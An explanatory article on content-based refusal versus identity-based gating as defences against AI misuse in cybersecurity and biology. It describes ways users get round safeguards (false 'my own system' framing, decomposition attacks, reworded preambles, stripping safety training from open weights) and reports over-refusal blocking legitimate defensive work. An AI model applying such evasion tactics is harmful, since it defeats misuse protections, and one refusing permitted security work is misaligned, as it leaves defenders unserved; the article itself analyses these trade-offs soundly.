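# Content-based refusal and access-based gating as defences against AI misuse

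## What is the disagreement about?

Content-based refusal and access-based gating are two methods AI developers use to prevent misuse of their models. Under content-based refusal, the model or a filter attached to it decides whether to help based only on the request and the conversation, without verified information about the person asking. Under access-based gating, the developer reserves a model or a capability for users who have passed a check of identity, occupation or purpose. Both methods address the problem that some AI capabilities are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. The problem is most pressing in cybersecurity and biology, where companies, security researchers and scientists disagree about which method handles it better and whether either does much good.

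In December 2025 the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, announced a critical vulnerability in a part of it that runs on web servers. An outsider could use the flaw to run their own code on someone else's server. Code that takes advantage of a flaw in this way is called an exploit. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes a demonstration in which a user gives the model the flaw's public catalogue number and asks for a working exploit with instructions. A company that has just installed the fix might make this request, because running the exploit against its own server is the most direct test of whether the fix works. A thief might make the same request, word for word, to attack servers whose owners have not installed the fix yet.

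In a demonstration by OpenAI, the same prompt asking for an exploit got different responses depending on whether the company had vetted the user. For an ordinary user, the system either flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk or declined to write the exploit and offered a version scanner and detection rules instead. The same model wrote the exploit for a vetted user, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. Because the demonstration is OpenAI's own, it shows how the system is designed but gives little evidence of how reliably it works.

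An explanation in the request does not help much, since anyone can write one. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide from a company that works on AI security, points out that a user can disguise a harmful query with a phrase about testing "my own system", or split it into steps that each look innocent. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe giving three leading models two requests for identical actions (collecting stored credentials and wiping the logs). Only the opening words differed, but all three models refused one version and complied with the other. Honest explanations can also backfire. The tests in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused more often when users said they were authorised, for instance by saying that they were on the "blue team", the defending side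 in a security exercise.

The React request is therefore a grey-zone request, meaning its harmfulness depends on who makes it and why, which its text does not reveal. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) introduces the term and gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask that, and so might somebody who wants a virus to escape the immune system.

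Many requests are clearly harmless or clearly harmful. Linder and colleagues describe a series of requests that give an attacker increasing help. Asking a model to check private code for unused imports is harmless. Asking it to look for common vulnerabilities gives an attacker a little help, and asking it to write exploits for whatever it finds provides a large part of an attack. If the user also asks the model to search the internet for targets and run the exploits against them, the model does nearly all of the attacker's work. The React request belongs with the exploit writing, which is harmful enough to worry a developer but is also part of a security tester's ordinary work.

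A system that sees only the text has to give the company and the thief the same answer. If it refuses, it rejects the company's legitimate request, which is an over-refusal. If it complies, it helps the thief, which is an under-refusal. Irregular considers it nearly impossible to write a policy that avoids both errors. A stricter policy produces more over-refusals and a looser one more under-refusals, though better information about the request or the user can reduce both.

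### Other ways to limit misuse

Developers have other tools besides these two. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published when GPT-4 was a leading model, listed six techniques and judged none of them wholly reliable. Four work on the text of requests and answers:

- Fine-tuning is further training, which can teach a model to decline certain requests.
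- Filters screen what users send and what the model returns. The usual filter today is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that flags risky requests or answers.
- System prompts are standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight.
- In rejection sampling the model drafts several answers, and the user sees only the one that scores best on a measure such as harmlessness.

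One of the other two techniques is to remove harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Developers can do this only before training, and in a case like React's, a model that knew nothing about exploits would be a poor assistant to the company as well as to the thief. The other technique is to monitor use, and then warn, restrict or ban people who keep sending requests that the filters block. Monitoring catches people only after they have started trying, and a ban does little if the same person can open a new account under another name.

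Clifford's list omits identity checks, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes them. It describes access restrictions as vetting a user's identity, trustworthiness and intended use, and adds that developers must also check whether later queries match the stated purpose. Refusal training and automated detection remain standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes both among its mitigations and considers it an open question whether training methods can make a model's refusals robust.

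Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, also for GovAI, sort the options by when they act. A developer can keep a capability from the attacker, somebody can limit the damage once an attack is under way, or the authorities can punish the attacker afterwards. For the React flaw, that would mean withholding the exploit, repairing the exposed servers quickly, and revoking accounts or prosecuting. Anderljung and Hazell prefer the later measures where they suffice, because early ones tend to block good uses along with bad. They accept early restrictions when the possible harm is severe, when later measures work poorly alone, or when the developer can aim the restriction narrowly. Content-based refusal and access-based gating are both early restrictions that developers try to aim narrowly.

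Almost all of these measures depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers the model learned in training, and run or alter them without the developer's permission. They can often disable filters by changing a few lines of code, and Clifford cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several of Meta's Llama models for under $200. Material left out of the training data is still missing from the downloaded model, but further training can add it.

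### Where gating came from

The idea of gating is older than the current dispute. When Shevlane (2022) wrote *Structured Access*, the debate was mostly about which models and code researchers should release and which they should hold back. Shevlane thought this question left out a better option. Sharing only part of the practical know-how is not a safe compromise, because people then know either too little to use the technology or enough to use it for anything. A developer can instead keep the model on its own servers and let people use it remotely, which Shevlane called structured access.

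The arrangement allows both software-level controls, which are part of the AI system itself, and procedural controls, which govern how people access it. Content-based refusal is a software-level control, and gating is a procedural one. For example, a developer could prevent a language model from being used for medical diagnosis by turning away users who want it for that purpose, while leaving medical text in the training data. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which only approved users could access, and the chapter already mentions tiers of access for different kinds of user. It also considers the objection that such a system concentrates power in developers' hands, and suggests that governments or outside bodies could set the rules.

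GPT-3's approval process controlled access to the whole model. Restricting a single sensitive capability of a widely available model to qualified people came later. In July 2024, the survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* discussed requiring credentials, such as certification as a cybersecurity expert, for access to certain capabilities, and described such proposals as hypothetical. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both running programmes of this kind for security work.

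### Three positions

One view is that the decision to refuse a request should depend on its content. Supporters would ask how much the requested exploit adds to an attack, how much damage it could do and how much it helps defenders, and would then apply the same decision to every user. The content provides more evidence than the user's stated purpose. Irregular, for instance, suggests that a reasonable policy might refuse exploits for flaws published days ago and allow them for older flaws that most owners should have repaired.

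On this view, identity is weak evidence. A check establishes who opened an account, but a person with good credentials can still misuse an exploit or lose the account to a thief. OpenAI requires its vetted users to have protection against phishing, which is sensible because a stolen account keeps its permissions. Identity checks may also be unfair, since a volunteer who maintains free software may need the React test as much as a bank does and have no employer to vouch for them. Linder and colleagues make the closest published case for judging content, but they don't adopt this whole position. They distrust stated intent, which is different from verified identity, and they name tiers of verified users as a promising extension of their framework.

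Others hold that the decision should depend on verified access. Wybitul argues that users can type whatever context they like, while an ID check or a professional certificate is harder to fake. Under such a rule, the thief who wants the React exploit needs a credential, where before a better cover story might have been enough. The company gets the exploit itself instead of a version scanner. For the argument to work, identity only has to be better evidence of intent than the text is. Its supporters have to accept some exclusion, and Wybitul concedes that requiring certificates could shut out legitimate researchers in countries where they are unavailable.

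The third position is that both methods mostly burden honest users. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the product engineer who blogs as techtipsy describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found a security flaw in the engineer's own product, and then a safeguard stopped it partway through a one-line repair. To get past the block, the engineer would have had to apply for verification, which meant handing over an identity document, waiting several working days and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no promise of approval. Content-based refusal had stopped the work, and the engineer found the remedy offered by gating unacceptable. This is one angry account, but security firms and news outlets report similar trouble. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* is named for the burden on defenders when safeguards block their work, and OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding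 the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* blames both vetted programmes and guardrails.

Some critics go further and say that the restrictions cannot work. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, from security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, lists both limits on who may use a model and blocks on types of query among "futile" controls, since most of these controls do not reach models that people run on their own machines. The essay adds that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to analyse an attack against it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that nobody can now confine strong offensive capabilities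 to well-meaning users.

The complaint that safeguards burden defenders and the complaint that they are futile need different evidence, since safeguards could burden defenders heavily and still stop some attackers. The spread of open-weight models does not settle the dispute either. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI also expects models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon, and admits that past restrictions have hindered good-faith work. It concludes from this that it should vet defenders so that they get its best tools first. Much therefore depends on how far behind the freely available models are, and on what defenders can do before those models catch up with the restricted ones.

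The large developers already combine the two methods. Anthropic's general models block most cyber work but block less for security professionals who pass its checks, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI's vetted users still get refusals when they ask for help stealing credentials or deploying malware. In OpenAI's demonstration, the vetted user then asked the model to try the React exploit on a live server, and the model declined. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a more permissive version reserved for users who pass stronger checks, went ahead.

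The dispute is over which method developers should mainly rely on. A developer who relies on content sets one rule for React exploits, applies it to every user, and treats credentials as a minor adjustment. A developer who relies on access refuses such requests by default and vets users to tell the company from the thief. Someone who thinks the thief can get the exploit elsewhere would want the developer to help by default.

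## When does knowing who is asking change the right answer?

Wybitul's case for checking who is asking rests on three premises. The first is that the harm in a grey-zone request, such as the question about viral surface proteins, depends on who is asking and why. Attackers can exploit this with a decomposition attack. A model will usually refuse to explain how to modify a virus to evade the immune system, so the attacker breaks that goal into ordinary questions, each of which a virologist might ask, and collects the answers one at a time.

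The content of a request reveals more about its risk in some fields than in others. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, a paper on laboratories that run customers' experiments by machine, reports experts' view that most intermediate steps in viral rescue (recovering live virus from its genetic material) look like standard laboratory work. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests more easily because many dangerous sequences are distinctive. In cybersecurity, requests sometimes contain useful information that models fail to use. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested models on 430 tasks built from software vulnerabilities, each split into analysing the flaw, demonstrating it and writing an exploit. The models did not distinguish well enough between requests that would help an attacker a little and requests that would help a lot. Better judgement of content could therefore reduce the number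 of ambiguous requests that require an identity check.

Wybitul's next premise is that users can invent the context in a chat. The paper applies this to three families of safeguards. Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which takes it away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. Safety training and filters react to context, but the user supplies it. Better resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) would not solve the problem, since even a model that nobody could trick would have no reliable information about who was asking.

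The last premise is that verified context is harder to invent. But a biosafety certificate shows only that someone trained to work with pathogens, not what they currently intend to do. The argument also requires that people with credentials mean harm less often than people without them, which Wybitul mostly assumes.

### The proposed system

Wybitul proposes that a developer refuse grey-zone requests by default and answer them only for users who pass the check for that category. The developer and outside experts would first sort sensitive topics into categories by field and level of risk. In the paper's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an ID check, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certification.

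Existing rules mostly cover whole organisms or compounds, so the experts would have to divide the knowledge more finely. For a dangerous pathogen, they might separate how to obtain it, grow it, purify it and use the specialised equipment. Wybitul thinks this is feasible because the Chemical Weapons Convention already lists precursors as well as the controlled chemicals themselves. Wybitul also accepts that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that are also needed for legitimate work.

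For moderate risks, Wybitul suggests commercial identity services or ORCID, a registry of researchers, at a one-time cost of under $2 per user. These checks would mainly leave records for investigators and deter some attackers. Professional certificates would show that someone can handle sensitive material responsibly, which is harder to establish.

The system would classify each answer as the model writes it. If the answer clearly belongs to a category the user has no permission for, the system would refuse and tell the user which check would unlock it. If the classification is uncertain, it might let the model finish but keep more detailed logs and review the answer before showing it. Users who keep trying could face tighter restrictions.

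Developers could do the classifying in several ways. Training separate models that lack the restricted knowledge is secure but might mean maintaining dozens of them. Ordinary classifiers are more practical, but they are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit the difference. Wybitul proposes concentrating knowledge of each sensitive field in a separate module inside the model and checking the user's permissions when that module activates. An attacker who kept the module switched off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge.

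Wybitul calls the system a high-level proposal, describes the module idea as entirely theoretical, and reports no experiments on any part of the system.

Wybitul estimates that if a developer set the system up so badly that every question about pathogens required verification, 0.85% of queries would be affected. By comparison, one existing set of classifiers refuses roughly 0.5% of queries by mistake. The estimate comes from a million anonymised conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude, grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose names contained word stems such as "virus", "genom" and "immune".

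The 0.85% is a rough figure. The stems also included "neuro" and words beginning with "cell", so the count probably includes many queries unrelated to pathogens. But the data leave out companies and laboratories that use the model through other channels, where biology may be more common. An average over all queries also doesn't show how much the burden varies between individuals. Most users would never notice the system, but a virologist might encounter it in nearly every working conversation.

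### A rule for when a check matters

A simple decision rule shows when a check should change the answer. The rule and its numbers are this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that helping an honest user does an amount of good *B*, helping a malicious user does an amount of harm *H*, and refusing does neither. If *p* is the probability that the asker means harm, then helping does more good than harm on average when (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *H*. Rearranged, this becomes:

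*p* / (1 − *p*) < *B* / *H*

The developer should help if the odds that the asker means harm are lower than the ratio of benefit to harm.

If the odds that a request is malicious are 1 in 10,000 and the harm from misuse is 100,000 times the benefit of honest use, the right answer is to refuse. For every million honest users there would be 100 malicious ones, and helping them all would do a million units of good and ten million units of harm. Helping would be justified only if the odds of malice were below 1 in 100,000.

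If users must pass a check, then by Bayes' rule the odds that someone who passes is malicious equal the original odds multiplied by the malicious users' pass rate and divided by the honest users' pass rate.

| Malicious users' pass rate compared with honest users' | Odds of malice among those who pass | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 in 10,000 | Refuse |
| 1/5 | 2 in 100,000 | Refuse |
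| 1/10 | 1 in 100,000 | Tipping point |
| 1/50 | 2 in a million | Help |

If every honest user passes, the check with a ratio of 1/50 admits two of the 100 malicious users, who do 200,000 units of harm, while the honest users do a million units of good. The check with a ratio of 1/5 keeps out 80 malicious users, but the 20 it admits do twice as much harm as the honest users do good.

A check therefore matters only within a certain range of stakes. With the same starting odds, if the harm is less than 10,000 times the benefit, the developer should help everyone and need not check anyone. A check that malicious users pass at 1/50 of the honest rate raises that limit to 500,000 times the benefit, while one they pass at 1/5 of the honest rate raises it to only 50,000 times. If an answer could contribute to a pandemic and the harm is a billion times the benefit, malicious users would have to pass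 at less than 1/100,000 of the honest rate to justify helping. No realistic check is that good, so the developer should refuse even people with excellent credentials.

The text of a request changes the odds that the user is malicious, just as a credential check does. Someone who asks a model to attack a server they do not own has given strong evidence of malice that a credential would have to outweigh. Other clues are weaker. Linder and colleagues treat a request that legitimate users rarely make as a slight sign of malice, and point out that many honest tasks are rare too. A credential helps most when it is hard to fake and the text provides almost no evidence.

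The harm and benefit of helping are both measured against what would happen if the model refused. If a thief can get the React exploit from an open-weight model, neither refusing nor checking who is asking prevents much harm. If a version scanner would serve the company almost as well as the exploit, helping adds little benefit. The harm is also hard to estimate. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage, so the average depends heavily on a few extreme cases.

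### Do credentials say anything about intent?

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, published on Schneier on Security in July 2026, Bruce Schneier observes that any doctor knows how to poison someone and any bridge engineer knows how to blow up a bridge, yet murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. He attributes this to the years it takes to acquire such skills and to the moral and ethical code that the training also instils. Schneier does not present this as a defence of gating.

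Hacking used to require skill. Then people began to share ready-made attack tools, which "script kiddies" could use without understanding how they worked. AI makes this gap between skill and ability far wider. According to Schneier, people who have the ability without the skill are often outsiders who don't belong to a professional community or follow its norms.

If this is right, a credential that takes years to earn is some evidence of good intent. Schneier does not draw that conclusion, and the essay predicts that the big companies' guardrails will fail in the long term as open models spread. Malicious people might be scarcer among credential holders because of the training itself, or because long courses put off people who are impatient to do harm. The cause hardly matters to a developer, but the developer needs to know how much scarcer they are, and Schneier gives no rates.

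Engineers were overrepresented in one study of violent Islamists. Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of those whose education they could trace, 69% had at least started higher education, compared with enrolment of about 12% in the Arab world in the 1980s. Of the 178 whose subject was known, 78 (44%) had studied engineering, compared with 18% of male students in the countries where they could make the comparison.

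Gambetta and Hertog found almost no engineers in left-wing groups such as Germany's Red Army Faction, and engineers were less dominant in non-violent Islamist movements than in violent ones. Their preferred explanation for this pattern combines engineers' frustrated prospects in Islamic countries with a particular mindset.

The study is weak evidence about professionals who ask AI models for help, because it includes people who never finished their degrees and because violent engineers are a tiny fraction of all engineers. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that technical training reliably turns people away from violence. It also suggests that a credential can be good evidence in one population and poor evidence in another.

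Professional norms may be less explicit than Schneier's account implies, at least in biology. The Swiss project *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* covered more than 30 academic institutes and learned of only one with specific guidelines for responsible behaviour. The do-it-yourself biology community, made up largely of people without institutional credentials, had written a code of ethics for its members. Participants from the institutes replied that their strict safety rules already covered much of the same content, and a laboratory can have strong norms without writing them down.

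### Insiders

Some people with excellent credentials mean harm. In April 2026 a US court sentenced two cybersecurity professionals to four years each in prison for ransomware attacks in 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. They extorted about $1.2 million in Bitcoin from one victim, together with a third man who worked as a negotiator for ransomware victims. He also secretly gave the attackers he negotiated with information that helped them demand more. He later received 70 months, according to the department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. A check of occupation alone would have given no reason to turn any of the three away.

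In 2001 somebody posted five letters containing anthrax to American media outlets and the Senate. Investigators attributed the attack to Bruce Ivins, a biologist working for the Department of Defense. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, point out that screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA would have treated Ivins's employer as a legitimate customer. They argue that biosecurity policy concentrates on keeping outsiders out, and that policy meetings devote an inordinate amount of time to amateur "biohackers" and much less to well-funded professional laboratories.

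These cases show that insiders exist, but not how common they are. Their share of malicious askers limits how well any credential check can work. If one in ten malicious askers holds a genuine credential, at least one in ten will pass, however good the check is at detecting forgeries. In the worked example, one in ten is the tipping point.

The mathematical model of biological attacks in *Who Should We Fear More* gives some idea of when insiders matter most. It assumes that an attacker must succeed at a chain of separate steps and that a few actors are far more capable than the rest. Under these assumptions, the most likely attacker is highly capable, even though less capable actors are much more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, the less capable actors quickly become the more likely attackers. If AI removes steps, more of the danger would come from people like Schneier's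 outsiders, who often lack credentials, so a check would keep out a larger share of the people who mean harm. This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from a count of real attacks.

Developers could also ask for more than a certificate. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* describes the requirements for American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Staff have a criminal-history check before they get access, and US law bars people with criminal records. Monitoring continues for as long as they work there, and colleagues watch for aggression, high stress or suspicious behaviour. This vetting reveals far more than a $2 identity check, but it depends on colleagues who see each other every day, which an AI company cannot arrange for its customers.

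Even this much scrutiny has limits. Marris and colleagues note that Ivins had undergone an evaluation. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* adds that staff with legitimate access may act under coercion, however good their intentions. OpenAI asks for identification and a professional use case before it grants access to its most capable cyber models, but concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

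### Honest people without credentials

Many capable people have no credential that a developer would recognise. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations. Schneier and David Lie argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that 50 companies, however well chosen, could not replace the expertise of the whole research community. The chosen companies included the makers of the most widely used software, but medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software need specialists who know them. An attacker with that knowledge could use the model to find flaws that Anthropic's own engineers would miss.

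Schneier and Lie objected to one private company deciding which parts of society's infrastructure to defend first, not to gating itself. They described the choice to hold the model back as evidence of seriousness and wanted wider, structured access for academics and specialists in particular fields.

Excluding honest people deprives them of help and also makes the credential weaker evidence that a user is honest. Suppose again that 2% of malicious users pass a check. If all the honest users pass, the ratio of the malicious pass rate to the honest one is 1/50, and the developer should help. If only a fifth of the honest users pass, because the rest have no certificate or refuse to hand over an ID, the ratio rises to 1/10 and the advantage of helping disappears. Tightening the entry requirements therefore improves the odds only if it excludes a larger share of malicious users than of honest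 ones.

### Is gating a strict improvement?

Wybitul claims that gating can be a strict improvement on refusal alone if the developer requires verification only for requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users can accept the refusal, as they do now, or complete the check and get an answer. Wybitul argues that safety need not suffer, because the developer can make the check strict enough to deter the vast majority of attackers.

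Letting users verify themselves to get past a refusal leaves legitimate users no worse off, as long as the model refuses the same requests as before. The engineer who blogs as techtipsy was unwilling to go through verification, but a refusal with no way around it would have been no better. Users who complete the check presumably think the answer is worth the trouble and the loss of privacy.

The claim about safety is weaker, because a check that deters most attackers still lets through some whom a blanket refusal would have stopped. In the worked example, a developer who opens a refused category behind the 1/5 check does a million units of good and two million units of harm, so it would have been better to keep refusing. Gating is therefore strictly better for users, but it makes the world better off only if the check is good enough for the stakes. Wybitul could reply that refusals already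 fail against determined attackers. If attackers who could pass the check can already get the same answers with a jailbreak, opening the category adds less harm than the example assumes.

Once a verification programme exists, a developer might start refusing requests that it would previously have allowed, because it can send annoyed professionals to an application form. Users who cannot or will not verify would then be worse off than before.

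Part of Wybitul's proposal would do this on purpose, because stopping decomposition attacks requires the developer to demand verification for some knowledge that anyone can get from the model today. Wybitul accepts that even a perfect system would burden legitimate users somewhat, and suggests that developers try it on a small scale and adjust the thresholds as they learn. He expects the present arrangement to remain the default in many fields, but thinks the benefits of verification already outweigh the burden in pathogen biology. That judgement relies on the 0.85% estimate and on the expectation that a check would deter at least some attackers, though nobody has measured how many.

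## How do models and filters judge a request by its content?

Most people who use an AI model have never passed an identity check, so the developer's system has only the conversation to judge. The developer usually builds this system in layers, by writing a policy on which requests are acceptable, training the model to follow it, and adding classifiers that check requests and answers in case the model makes a mistake. Requests that the system will not answer in full may get a refusal, a partial answer or an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), calls this approach defence in depth, in which each layer has gaps but the layers together make the model much harder to misuse.

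### Writing the policy

Linder and colleagues at Irregular consider it too crude to ban whole topics or refuse any request that involves a known attack technique, because defenders use many of the same techniques. They compare two nearly identical requests for help making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a Cisco network device. Both requests fall in the same class in three standard catalogues of attack methods. But the Windows request is routine administration, and antivirus software would probably notice abuse. Few legitimate users need to do this on the Cisco device, where the work takes an expert and abuse is harder to detect.

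Their own framework, published in February 2026, rates each request on five dimensions. Security experts wrote example requests and labelled them while ignoring any stated intent. They then searched for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different decisions, and revised the dimensions until they found no more obvious pairs.

| Dimension | What the experts rate | Categories, from lowest to highest |
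|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out by complying | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user meant to attack | Negligible or none; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | Technical non-expert; apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience); practitioner (3–10 years); expert (10 years or more) |
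| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would ask for this | Extremely rare or no legitimate use; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

Linder and colleagues estimate how useful an answer is to an attacker by combining the harm the attack could do with how much the answer raises its chance of success. An answer raises that chance more if it does a large part of the work and if the work takes rare expertise. A sophisticated answer is also more useful to defenders, because it gives the less experienced ones a skill they lack. The experts assess the attacker's gain for each answer separately, since a few attacks cause most of the damage, but add up the defensive value across all users. The framework estimates the harm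 *H* and the benefit *B* in the previous section's decision rule in some detail, while the expected frequency gives a weak hint about *p*, the chance that the asker means harm.

The first section's requests about private code cover all four contribution categories. Checking for unused imports contributes nothing, and scanning for common vulnerabilities contributes minimally. Writing exploits for those vulnerabilities contributes meaningfully, though the attacker still has to find a target and use the exploit. Writing the exploits, finding targets and attacking them counts as full or near-full automation.

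The experts judge how much work the attacker has left, not just how many steps. If an action could be part of several attacks, they judge it by the largest contribution it could reasonably make to any of them.

The decision depends on more than the contribution rating. Linder and colleagues rate a similar scan, in which the model also proposes repairs, as quite common among defenders, so refusing it would inconvenience many honest users. A request for exploits is harder to decide because the exploits could do serious damage but could also let a defender test a repair.

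The categories allow 1,600 combinations of ratings, and a policy has to assign each of them to help or refusal. Linder and colleagues draw three example policies as decision trees and recommend none of them. The strictest tree uses only two dimensions: it allows a request if the offensive risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. The other two trees use all five. These are some of the outcomes they list:

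| Ratings of the request | Permissive policy | Less permissive policy | Two-dimension policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contribution, low risk, practitioner, significant benefit, quite common | Help | Help | Help |
| Meaningful contribution, medium risk, apprentice, significant benefit, quite common | Help | Help | Refuse |
| Meaningful contribution, medium risk, apprentice, significant benefit, quite uncommon | Help | Refuse | Refuse |
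| Meaningful contribution, medium risk, expert, moderate benefit, quite common | Help | Refuse | Refuse |
| Meaningful contribution, high risk, expert, negligible benefit, quite uncommon | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Under the less permissive policy, a single rating can change the decision. The policy allows an apprentice-level request that honest users often make but refuses one that they rarely make, even though the other ratings are identical. The two-dimension policy refuses everything of medium risk, including a request to review a company's domain-name settings and suggest more secure ones. Linder and colleagues say that this policy would block many useful defensive requests. In their published outcomes, they also mark a request with low risk and moderate benefit as refused, apparently by mistake, since the two-dimension policy should allow it.

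### What the framework leaves open

Linder and colleagues also rated the request to collect stored credentials and wipe the logs, which three leading models refused in one wording and accepted in another. The experts rated its contribution as meaningful, its risk as medium, its complexity as low to moderate, its defensive benefit as limited and its expected frequency as low. The ratings are the same for both wordings, because an explicitly malicious preamble changes the stated intent but not the requested actions. A policy based on these ratings would therefore treat both versions the same way.

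The finding comes from a single pair of requests, so it shows that the inconsistency exists but not how common it is. Refusing someone who announces a malicious purpose seems reasonable. It is more worrying that all three models agreed to collect credentials and delete logs when the preamble was different.

Linder and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about some of the framework's ratings. For example, the experts could not agree whether extracting data from the file in which Windows servers store account information takes an apprentice or a practitioner. Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that experts rate expected frequency largely from their own careers, and would prefer data on actual use. For the other dimensions, they suggest combining the labels of several experts.

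The framework also doesn't include an automatic way to produce the ratings. A developer would have to train a classifier on expert-labelled requests, and the classifier would add its own mistakes to the experts'. Finally, the framework assesses each request in isolation, so it can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps. Linder and colleagues therefore describe it as necessary but insufficient without controls that examine a user's requests together.

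### Training the model to use judgement

Developers train a model to follow a policy using examples that people or other models have produced from it. Since no policy can list every request, they must also teach the model how to handle borderline cases. Anthropic and OpenAI have published different approaches to this.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, has the model consider everyone who might plausibly send a message and treat its answer as a policy for all of them. The people who send the React request might include administrators testing a repair, students, professional testers and some thieves. As with the similar decision rule in the previous section, the model can help if misuse would do little harm, even though some senders are malicious, but should refuse if misuse could kill many people, even though nearly all senders are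 honest.

Under this approach, a claim such as "I am a penetration tester" (someone organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses) narrows the likely senders to real testers and attackers who expect the claim to work. The claim can therefore decide a close case when the stakes are modest, but it should not be enough to obtain an answer that would be disastrous in the hands of a few liars.

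OpenAI introduced its approach, safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. The company had trained its earlier model o3 either to comply or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

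Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the apparent intent of the question. The model first learns from examples to choose between answering directly, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with an explanation and some alternatives. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. Two other models score each answer between 0 and 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*), and the reward is their product:

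*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose, with invented scores, that a working exploit gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the flaw and how to detect and repair it might get 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Training would push the model towards the explanation.

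OpenAI's policy for requests that could assist crime sets the limit at "meaningful facilitation", meaning an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions.

Under this policy, claiming to be a penetration tester should make little difference, because the claim does not make an exploit any less useful to a thief. When GPT-5 received the pyrotechnics request, it withheld the numbers but recommended the relevant safety standards, the manufacturer's data and certified equipment in case the user was preparing a permitted professional display. A real professional can follow that advice without proving anything to the model. However, the scoring models receive the request along with the answer, so a claim in the request could still influence what the model learns.

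If a user admits harmful intent, for example by saying that they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. Treating admissions and reassurances differently makes sense because an attacker gains nothing by admitting to a crime but may gain a lot by claiming to be a professional.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Because GPT-5 is also more capable than o3, they trained two versions of another model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53%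 of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The improvement in helpfulness comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. The company's automatic scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark by definition and safety advice a higher one, even if the user already knows the advice. A response can therefore score higher without giving a tester the working exploit they need.

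### Classifiers

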